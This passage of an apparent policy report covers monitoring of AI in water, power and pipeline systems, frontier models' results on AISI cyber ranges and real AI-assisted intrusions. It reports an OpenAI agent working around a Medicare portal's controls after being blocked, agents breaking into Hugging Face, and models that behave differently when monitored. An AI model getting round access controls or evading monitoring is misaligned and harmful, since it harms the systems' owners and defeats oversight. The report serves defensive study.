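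In guidance written with the NSA, CISA and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it is too unreliable to justify dismissing a change. The French lockdown changed demand within days without any attack. The same guidance lists a change of units from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that would also be abrupt. A patient intruder could also avoid causing a sudden change.

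Detectors cannot be expected to tell a natural fault from a cyberattack either. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports on an exercise in which teams attacked the SWaT plant. Some of the plant's motorised valves failed from time to time, and the two detection systems under study detected the odd behaviour but could not determine whether a fault or an attack had caused it.

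Staff often have evidence that the detector lacks. For example, if the maintenance log shows that a crew replaced a valve in the morning, the replacement probably explains an alarm about that valve in the afternoon, and someone can inspect the valve to check. If no work was logged, staff need to explain the alarm before they add the behavior that triggered it to the baseline, because retraining the detector to stop unexplained alarms may make it ignore intrusions.

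### Retraining and its security cost

Retraining can restore accuracy, but it replaces a model the operator has tested with an untested one. The new model may be worse at its main task even when the usual measure of training success has improved. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this under unusually favourable conditions, updating a detector only on data that the benchmark labelled as normal. No real plant could do this, because it does not know in advance which readings are attacks. The paper repeated the test in 180 settings, covering nine groups of datasets, four ways of adjusting the model and five random starting points.

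Detection clearly improved in 90 of the 180 settings. On SWaT the average gain was about 12 percentage points on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but on one other dataset detection became almost nine points worse. When the detector itself had to select which readings were normal, as it would in a real plant, detection improved in only 27 settings. As intended, the updates made the model reproduce the selected data more accurately in every setting, but they did not reliably make it better at separating attacks from normal operation.

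Shi and colleagues found much the same when they modified a detector for HAI, an industrial control dataset. Its prediction error on normal data fell by 27%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of attack readings it caught rose from 67% to 72% when they scored the new model against the old baseline, but fell to 50% when they used a fresh one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 27% improvement in either case. Operators should therefore ask for detection results on recorded attacks, and for the baseline and threshold the vendor used.

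The timing of retraining also matters. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, Shi and colleagues found that updating every baseline was hardly better on average than updating none. Updating only the baselines that no longer fitted the data worked better than either. All eight combinations whose baseline still fitted became worse after an update. Shi and colleagues chose which baselines to update after looking at each complete recording, which an operator cannot do in advance, and the rule worked poorly on short runs from a chemical plant. The results are still a good argument against retraining on a fixed schedule.

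Attackers can target the data used to retrain a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore wants organisations to protect this data as carefully as the original training data, and to verify and validate a model each time it receives new data.

That advice is hard to apply to a detector that updates itself every hour, because no water utility could test 24 new models a day when even an ordinary OT update can take weeks. But the utility could test the updating procedure, limit how much the model may change without approval, and keep the last approved version running alongside the new one. If the two versions' outputs diverge, staff can investigate while the approved version keeps raising alarms. For larger changes, the utility could test the new model on recorded attacks and recent normal data before replacing the old one.

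## Frontier models in 2026: how risk rises while the deployed system stays the same

A water utility can retrain its detector carefully and still end the year at greater risk, because attackers' tools improve even if the plant doesn't change. Researchers can measure this improvement by having successive AI models attack the same unchanged network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. During 2026, new models completed ranges that no earlier model had completed.

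### Newer models on the same network

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

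| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small corporate network) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial focus) | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
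| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are few, and the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The more interesting result is on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology. The first version got stuck in the range's office-IT sections, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole range. An operator that reviewed its defences only when a developer announced a new model would have missed this change, because the model's name stayed the same.

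The clearest contrast comes from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and an older one in none. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

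AISI lists many limits to these results. The two earlier ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models start with access to the network and face no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but nobody watches for intruders or responds to them. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the range's software lacked the latest patches. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

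The firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may well be compatible, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had no security team. Neither result directly measures what a model could do to a pump or turbine.

### What the time horizon measures

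AISI also tracks progress with a "cyber time horizon", which measures how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, here 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

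In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. If the doubling time is d months and stays constant, the growth after t months is:

Growth = 2^(t/d)

The next table shows this calculation for both estimates and for 4.1 and 5.0 months, the lowest and highest values AISI obtained when it left out one model at a time.

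| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3-fold | 8-fold | 23-fold |
| 5.0 months | 5-fold | 28-fold | 147-fold |
| 4.7 months | 6-fold | 34-fold | 202-fold |
| 4.1 months | 8-fold | 58-fold | 440-fold |

The last column is a good reason not to plan around any single figure. Removing one model from the data can change the three-year result from about 200-fold to 147-fold or 440-fold, and AISI's estimate from only three months earlier gives 23-fold.

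AISI says that its curve is a fit to past results, not a prediction. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already far exceeded it, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The test suite also has few tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. A 34-fold increase on Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would be about nine hours, near the top of the suite. A 202-fold increase would be 54 hours, which AISI could not measure without writing much longer tasks.

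The time horizon also does not measure the risk to a given plant, which depends on how often attackers try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would cause. For example, a water utility that faces five attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 5% chance of at least one successful attack that year. If cheap AI tools increase the number of attempts to 50, the chance rises to nearly 40%, even if no attacker has become more skilful. If the utility then removes the remote connection that all of these attackers rely on, the chance may fall close to zero while the time horizon keeps growing. A six-fold increase in task length could therefore mean much more than six times the risk at one plant and almost no extra risk at another.

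### Tests on industrial equipment

Private firms have tested models on equipment closer to what operators run. The consultancy Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that frontier models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The testers gave the models no engineering documents but told them which parts of the network to examine. The models needed a person's approval before they moved anything physical.

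The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on infrastructure, not carry them out. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so Frenos does not claim that they could find and attack a target unaided. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports a similar result for Claude and a type of controller that water utilities use.

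Booz Allen and Frenos both sell cybersecurity services and gain from alarming results. Their tests are still useful because they involve industrial targets, which most of AISI's published results do not.

How soon ordinary attackers will have such models depends partly on how quickly open-weight models improve, since anyone can download these and run them without the developer's monitoring. In Frenos's test, the best open-weight model produced workable plans in only 36.2% of attempts. AISI found that open models lagged the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By December 2026, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, according to Help Net Security, and he expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

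### How far real intruders have got

The best-documented case is an intrusion into a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the security firm Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work. Although nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, it identified a server that connected the office network to plant equipment and classified it as a valuable target. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

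Claude used only publicly known techniques, and Dragos concluded that AI had saved the attacker time and supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked. This is a change for utilities that relied on obscurity, but it is far from an AI system shutting down a waterworks. Dragos also said it had not seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in any of its real investigations. Because Dragos sells industrial monitoring, it has little commercial reason to play down the threat, so its statement deserves some weight.

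Attackers have caused physical damage by other means. In the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, but that is only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it, because a victim's logs record an intruder's actions, not who or what wrote the commands. In the Mexican case, investigators knew the attacker had used Claude because the security firm Gambit had recovered a large collection of the attacker's material.

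The same case shows how slowly such knowledge can reach other operators. The intrusion began in January, Gambit recovered the material in late February and published its findings in April, and Dragos published its analysis on 6 May. The next day, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, summarised it for utilities in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Discovering and analysing the attack took nearly all of the four months, so a faster summary would have helped very little.

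### Patching in hours or limiting the damage

Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, takes the pessimistic view that infrastructure operators are "running out of time". If models can find and exploit flaws within hours, operators need to patch within hours too. Haigh advises this, and also tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Few industrial plants could patch that quickly, because their updates have to wait for tests and a scheduled outage. Requiring faster patching would not remove that wait, and officials can take years to revise a requirement.

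An optimist could reply that an intruder who gets in still has to reach the equipment and do something harmful with it. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones with controlled crossings, can block the route, and staff can run the process by hand if the control system fails. Besides patching, Haigh wants organisations to take internet-facing systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and to plan how to isolate and recover whatever an intruder compromises.

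Booz Allen's test partly supports both sides. Segmentation slowed the models, and a setting on one machine blocked an attempt to start its motor remotely. But the models often found another way and eventually achieved every objective. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary communication methods, which faster patching would not have stopped. In Monterrey, too, a login kept the attacker out of the industrial gateway. Operators that cannot patch quickly can therefore do useful work in the meantime, starting with passwords and remote connections.

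Segmentation can also fail without anyone noticing. AISI built Zero Energy with help from a specialist security company, and the NCSC helped review its design, yet an error in one router still let the models reach internal systems the designers had meant to protect. A water utility with two IT staff should expect to make similar mistakes. It needs to test the barriers repeatedly rather than rely on a diagram from the year of installation.

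Few organisations in the SANS Institute survey could fully sustain manual control for more than two days, and the British turbine plant was out for four days. The optimists are probably right that good separation and practised staff can prevent an intrusion from becoming a disaster, but it is much less clear how many operators have either.

### The Medicare portal: 84 days without notice

Isolation and manual control help only if someone knows about the intrusion. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching public spending on medicine and worked around the portal's controls after they blocked its access to some information. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found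 no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The portal controls no physical equipment, so the case is relevant here mainly because of what happened afterwards.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* gives the timeline. The agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI found out about the access in August, during a wider review that it began partly because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It notified Services Australia, the government agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the notice was an email to the agency's public mailbox. Services Australia reported the incident to the national cybersecurity centre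 five days later, and the prime minister's office learned of it the following weekend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the government as well.

The access went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, until OpenAI discovered it at some point in August. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why the government's systems detected nothing. Better monitoring of the portal might have revealed the access sooner, but it could not have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling the agency.

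The contract terms that CISA and its partners recommend would not have covered this case, because they bind an operator's own vendors, and this agent came from a test at another company. A legal deadline for operators to report incidents would not have helped much either, since Services Australia had nothing to report until OpenAI wrote to it. A developer that discovers such an intrusion should have a duty to notify the victim quickly, and it needs to know whom to contact. Many small utilities probably have only a general mailbox, where a warning about an AI agent would be mixed in with billing questions. Operators can fix the contact problem themselves by publishing a security address that someone reads every day.

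### What developers offer defenders

Developers have begun to offer defenders more help with frontier models. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak, and Anthropic accompanied Mythos Preview with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right about the benchmarks, defenders have less reason to relax, because early access to one model gains them little time when a rival's model is just as capable.

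Defenders may need special access because safeguards against attackers can also block defenders. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An engineer who asks how an intruder could stop the utility's pumps may use much the same words as the intruder, so the developer has to know who is asking. With suitable access, a utility could run a small-scale version of AISI's tests by keeping a test copy of its control network, letting each new model attack the copy, and recording which barriers still held. Because the plant would stay the same, any change in the results would come from the attacker's side.

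Finding software flaws helps industrial operators less quickly than it helps offices, because a plant may not install the resulting updates for weeks. Meanwhile, attackers can study each published update to learn what it fixes. A programme that finds a thousand flaws could therefore leave slow-patching operators more exposed for a time, unless vendors also explain how to protect a controller until it can be updated.

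It is unclear whether Daybreak or Anthropic's initiative collects operators' findings or passes them to the officials who write requirements. Useful records would include the product and software version, how long the plant took to be able to install the fix, and what protected the equipment in the meantime. Records from a few dozen utilities could help a regulator judge whether patching pump controllers within hours is realistic or whether a rule should require network separation instead. Developers have more commercial reason to publicise the flaws their models find than the fixes their customers could not install. Before joining such a programme, an operator should therefore secure the right to share its own results with its regulator and its sector's information-sharing centre.

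## NIST's monitoring study: the obstacles to continuous assessment

Many organisations find it difficult to monitor an AI system after deployment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the reasons. NIST published their work in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The study offers few solutions and does not treat infrastructure separately, but most of the obstacles also exist in a pumping station, and some are worse there.

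### How CAISI gathered the evidence

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small and invitation-only, one for 33 federal staff and one for 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The third drew 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. CAISI counts about 200 outside experts in total, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, but the study's appendix gives the total as "over 250".

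The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding works that these cited or that workshop attendees recommended. Reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and extracts from the papers by theme (thematic coding), assigning each to a category of monitoring. If a statement described a problem, they also labelled it a gap (a neglected area), a barrier (a known obstacle) or an open question. For example, one attendee asked how to tell when a model has become stale. The reviewers filed this question under functionality monitoring, as evidence that drift is hard to detect.

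The study reports what informed people said and does not measure how often each obstacle prevents operators from monitoring their systems. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. The study centres on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other machine learning. The federal departments it names include Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, but not Energy or Transportation. The study contains no industrial cases, so the plant examples that follow are invented.

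### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which they admit overlap. The last column applies each category to a water utility whose pump controllers contain an AI model.

| Category | What it measures | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of pump faults that the model catches |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure gives consistent service | How often the model stops responding |
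| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often control-room staff dismiss alerts unchecked |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Whether a red team can deceive the model with false readings |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Whether the logs go back as far as the rules demand |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects far beyond the immediate users | Whether one faulty model could affect many towns at once |

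The categories are useful mainly for asking vendors what they monitor. A company that sells "continuous monitoring" may check only that its servers are running. This is operational monitoring, and it can miss a steady decline in the quality of a model's answers if the model still responds to every request on time.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be underexplored. That seems plausible, but the difference could also reflect who attended.

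### Few methods have proved themselves in live use

Attendees said they had no agreed standard for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They were also unsure whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. For example, two water utilities might use the same leak-prediction model, but one tracks how many alerts its staff reject while the other tracks how far the input data have shifted since installation. If both tell the regulator that the model is "stable", the regulator cannot compare or combine the two statements.

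Some of this variety is unavoidable because different uses of AI need different monitoring. A dam and a railway signalling system cannot have the same alarm limits, but their operators could use the same format to report what they measured, over what period and against which baseline.

The lack of tested methods is a more serious problem. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of these. Another 24 had been evaluated on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine in live use. The review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had evidence of real-world deployment, so the unevaluated ones are not just laboratory ideas.

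Many tool vendors offer customer numbers instead. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its platform, but that number doesn't measure how many failures the platform detects. Naveed and colleagues found evaluations in sectors including manufacturing, telecommunications and finance, but they don't mention electricity or water.

A legal duty to monitor cannot fill this gap, because a company could comply by using a method that detects very little. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, notes that the EU AI Act binds providers of high-risk systems to monitor them even though the methods are not ready. He slightly overstates the case by saying that no validated methods exist, since Rao and colleagues call them "nascent".

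Closing the gap requires research funding and operators willing to host trials. NIST has also begun to publish methods. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, AI 200-2, that sets out four stages for an organisation to design its own assessment. This flexibility suits operators whose plants differ, but two utilities could follow all four stages and still produce results that aren't comparable.

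### Outcomes that nobody records

The difficulty of getting ground truth was a repeated complaint at the workshops and in the papers. Naveed and colleagues found this problem in 15 sources, and note that true outcomes may arrive late, never arrive, or become impossible to observe because someone acted on the prediction.

A utility might use a model to rank 1,000 sections of buried pipe by their risk of leaking, dig up the 50 with the highest scores because that is all it can afford, and find leaks in 40. It would then know that 80% of these warnings were right, but not how many of the other 950 sections were leaking. The model could have missed five leaks there or 200.

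The utility can find out by inspecting some pipes that the model rated as sound. If it chose 60 of the 950 at random and found no leaks, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 45 of the 950 were leaking. That limit is useful, but the inspections cost more than the original 50 and would look like a waste to an accountant because they found nothing. Money can therefore remove much of this obstacle, provided that managers understand why they should spend it on inspecting equipment that seems healthy.

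Technical methods can reduce the need for confirmed outcomes. In a 2025 paper cited by Rao and colleagues, Dolin and others argue for research into monitoring that needs fewer of them. Operators can also use a proxy, such as unexplained night-time flow in place of confirmed leaks. Naveed and colleagues list validating such proxies among six priorities for future work, so operators should check a proxy against some real outcomes before relying on it.

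Attacks are harder, because random inspection will rarely find one. An operator has to create its own examples through red teaming.

### Baselines and limits that nobody set

Even an operator with good measurements needs something to compare them with. Workshop attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and said that organisations needed limits that would trigger a review or correction. They were also unsure what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly.

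Suppose a utility switches on its pump model in April, and by January control-room staff are complaining about too many alerts. Nobody recorded how many alerts the model produced in its first months. Even with those counts, cold water and winter demand might explain the rise, so the utility would need about a year of records to tell a seasonal pattern from a decline in the model's performance. Nobody knows who is authorized to switch the model off, either.

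This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. The utility needs to start recording on the first day and agree on a rule in advance. For example, if staff check 20 alerts and find 18 of them false, a named engineer must decide within two days whether to keep the model running. The numbers will be partly arbitrary at first, but an arbitrary limit that triggers a review is better than arguing later about what to do. A contract can require the vendor to supply results from its acceptance tests, which give the utility an initial baseline.

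*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a partial remedy for outdated thresholds, which is to recalibrate them on a regular schedule and after major system changes. Recalibrating after major changes is sound. Recalibrating on a schedule needs care, because Shi and colleagues found that attack detectors got worse when someone updated baselines that still fitted the data. An operator can review its thresholds every quarter without changing them each time.

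### Scattered logs

Attendees reported difficulty with logging across distributed infrastructure, where no single machine records everything. In a plant, the controller might log its own commands, the historian might keep the sensor readings, and the vendor's cloud might hold the model's outputs. Suppose a pump stops at 02:10, but the controller's clock runs four minutes fast and logs the stop at 02:14. If an engineer's laptop connected at 02:12, the pump would appear to have stopped after the connection. An investigator could spend a day examining the laptop, even though it connected two minutes after the pump stopped.

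Such problems are common across machine learning. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 31 sources reported difficulty tracing a fault through connected components, more than reported any other challenge. The reviewers divide an AI system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output. No source covered monitoring of all five layers, and only eight covered four.

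The operator can synchronise clocks and attach a common identifier to related events, though old controllers may support neither. These technical fixes don't give it access to logs held by other companies. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, participants noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records that an investigator needs. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they called for audit rights, clauses on incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. An operator should ask in particular for a fixed retention period, because a right to inspect logs doesn't help if the vendor deletes them after a week and the operator discovers the intrusion after a month.

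### Isolated sites and sensitive data

One attendee asked how to monitor AI in an air-gapped environment, one with no outside network connection. Rao and colleagues record the question but do not answer it. The question matters more in OT than in most of the settings they studied, because isolation is one of the best protections an old plant has.

The owner of a hydroelectric dam might run a vibration model on an isolated computer inside the station. If the monitoring tool works only as an online service, the owner has to either forgo the tool or connect the computer to the internet. Of the 60 tools that Naveed and colleagues list, 28 are commercial online platforms or cloud services. Another 22 are open-source, and an operator could in principle run some of these on site.

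Local monitoring therefore solves the technical problem, but someone at the dam has to read the results, and someone has to bring in each update on new attack methods. Carrying files in and out on portable drives can also introduce malicious software. Sites that can accept a one-way connection can send monitoring data out without that risk, but they are then no longer strictly air-gapped.

Monitoring data can also be sensitive. A detailed log of a water utility's pumps shows when its reservoirs are lowest and which stations have no backup. Household meter readings can reveal when people are away from home. Rao and colleagues cite research describing a trade-off between privacy and detail, as well as legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data or belong to business customers.

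One approach is to publish only summaries. For example, Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, reports patterns across many conversations. But summaries can hide when events happened, as the altered dates in the wind-farm data did. Another approach is to keep all the monitoring within one organisation, which protects the data but means each utility can learn only from its own experience. A change in law could let operators share detailed logs with a trusted body and protect those logs from public disclosure. An intruder could still steal them, so the body would need good security.

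### What vendors know and what they change

Attendees complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring", which affects both operators and vendors. Suppose a power company runs a vendor's model on a river turbine, and a flood fills the water with sediment. The company knows about the sediment, and the vendor knows whether the training data included any floods, but each would need both facts to judge whether the model's next warning is reliable.

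In an experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. The task was quite unlike diagnosing a turbine, but the result is a reason to doubt that an operator can learn everything important by watching a model's inputs and outputs.

The power company could remedy this through its contract, by asking the vendor for a description of the conditions in the training data and a contact who can answer questions during an incident. But many vendors buy their models from a developer and cannot disclose what the developer never told them, so the clause has to bind each company in the supply chain. One of CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals is for organisations to learn sooner about incidents at their vendors and service providers. Small utilities have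 little bargaining power, so a legal duty on every vendor would probably help them more than a template contract.

Vendors also change their products faster than operators can test them. One attendee described the struggle to ensure that new features in existing AI products could be monitored and complied with policy before they went live. If a vendor releases a new model every month and a utility needs six weeks to approve each one, the next model will arrive before the utility has approved the last.

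The utility could negotiate the right to stay on an approved version for a year. It should insist that security fixes remain available separately, or it will have to choose between an untested model and a known weakness. Vendors will charge for this arrangement because they have to maintain old versions alongside new ones. A regulator could instead require advance notice of every model change, which would help operators avoid surprises but wouldn't make the changes less frequent.

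The only barrier Rao and colleagues list specifically under security is that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

### Cost and scarce staff

Several attendees mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, and others said they struggled to hire AI experts or train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have blind spots and be overconfident. Better software will only partly solve these problems. Naveed and colleagues found that tools mostly automate detection and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating what they detect. Gaps in skills and unclear responsibilities were the second most frequently reported challenge, with 30 sources.

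If a tool raises five alerts a week and each takes an engineer three hours to trace, the work takes 15 hours a week. That is more than a third of a full-time job, at a utility that may have no engineer to spare. A more sensitive tool would raise more alerts and take up even more time.

Utilities can pay for more staff time, but people who understand both machine learning and pumps cannot be trained quickly. Several utilities could share an analyst. If eight of them use the same controller and half of their alerts come from one faulty update, the analyst can investigate the update once instead of eight times. The other alerts would still take as long as before. A law requiring every operator to employ a specialist would mostly raise specialists' salaries, at least for the first few years.

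### Who answers when operators ask for feedback

Rao and colleagues report that asking people how the system is doing is difficult. Attendees expected people to ignore automatic requests such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only when they were unhappy. According to a paper the researchers reviewed, people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or if they do not know that they can.

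The resulting bias can be large. Let p be the share of staff who are dissatisfied, and let d and s be the shares of dissatisfied and satisfied staff who answer. The share of answers that are negative is then:

Negative share = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × s]

Suppose 20 of 100 control-room staff are dissatisfied with a model. Half of them answer a survey, but only 5% of the satisfied staff do. The utility receives ten complaints and four favourable answers, so 71% of the responses are negative. If the vendor then fixes the model and the number of dissatisfied staff halves, the negative share falls only to about 53%. A manager who assumes the respondents represent all staff would conclude that most still dislike the model, when 90% are satisfied with it.

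Incident reports, by contrast, tend to understate problems. Besides the legal and reputational risks of reporting, attendees mentioned that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that some companies benefit from keeping unfavourable facts private. If ten of 50 utilities discover an undocumented internet link in the same pump controller but only two report it, the regulator sees a problem at 4% of utilities when the true figure is 20%. Operators' feedback may therefore contain too many complaints about annoyance and too few reports of danger, and combining the two does not cancel the errors.

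Even people willing to report a problem may be unsure where to send it. One attendee did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. Incident databases exist, but each uses its own criteria, and attendees thought current efforts depended too much on news coverage. News coverage is unlikely to include gradual failures, such as a controller that slowly stops recognising worn bearings.

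Operators can remove much of the survey bias. Instead of sending a questionnaire, a utility could have control-room staff choose a reason whenever they close an alert, such as "fault found", "no fault found" or "not checked". This takes a few seconds and covers both satisfied and dissatisfied staff, though tired staff may always press the same button. The utility could check a random sample of the answers against maintenance records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats user reports as a supplement to automated monitoring. This is sensible because staff can describe a problem that no sensor measures but cannot reliably show how common it is.

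Reluctance to disclose is mainly a legal and commercial problem. Simpler forms and a common format would reduce the work, but a company that fears a lawsuit would still have a reason not to report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification to a government body. Operators are more likely to exchange knowledge if the law keeps it confidential and stops regulators from using it to punish them. Governments can require formal notification, but operators cannot report what they have not detected, as in the Medicare case.

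Recent US efforts address little of this problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, but they are for developers whose AI agents misbehave during training or evaluation. A Senate bill from September 2026, which ExecutiveGov also describes, would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. The board might uncover facts that companies would rather keep private after a serious attack, but it would be much less likely to hear about the eight utilities that found an unexplained internet link and disconnected it without telling anyone.

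## US pipeline directives: cybersecurity rules rewritten after operators objected

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also regulates the security of oil and gas pipelines. In 2021 it gave pipeline operators detailed cybersecurity instructions. Operators objected, and a year later TSA replaced most of the instructions with required results. The rules were written for ordinary IT and operational technology (OT), but anyone drafting a requirement for AI models also has to choose between prescribing measures and requiring results.

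### Emergency rules after Colonial Pipeline

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of pipeline. According to TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the measures that protected the control systems interrupted fuel supplies. TSA had held the power to issue binding pipeline rules since 2007 but had relied on voluntary guidelines.

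After the attack, TSA used an emergency power that lets it issue a security directive without public notice or comment. A directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board consists of cabinet members and other senior officials, or their delegates.

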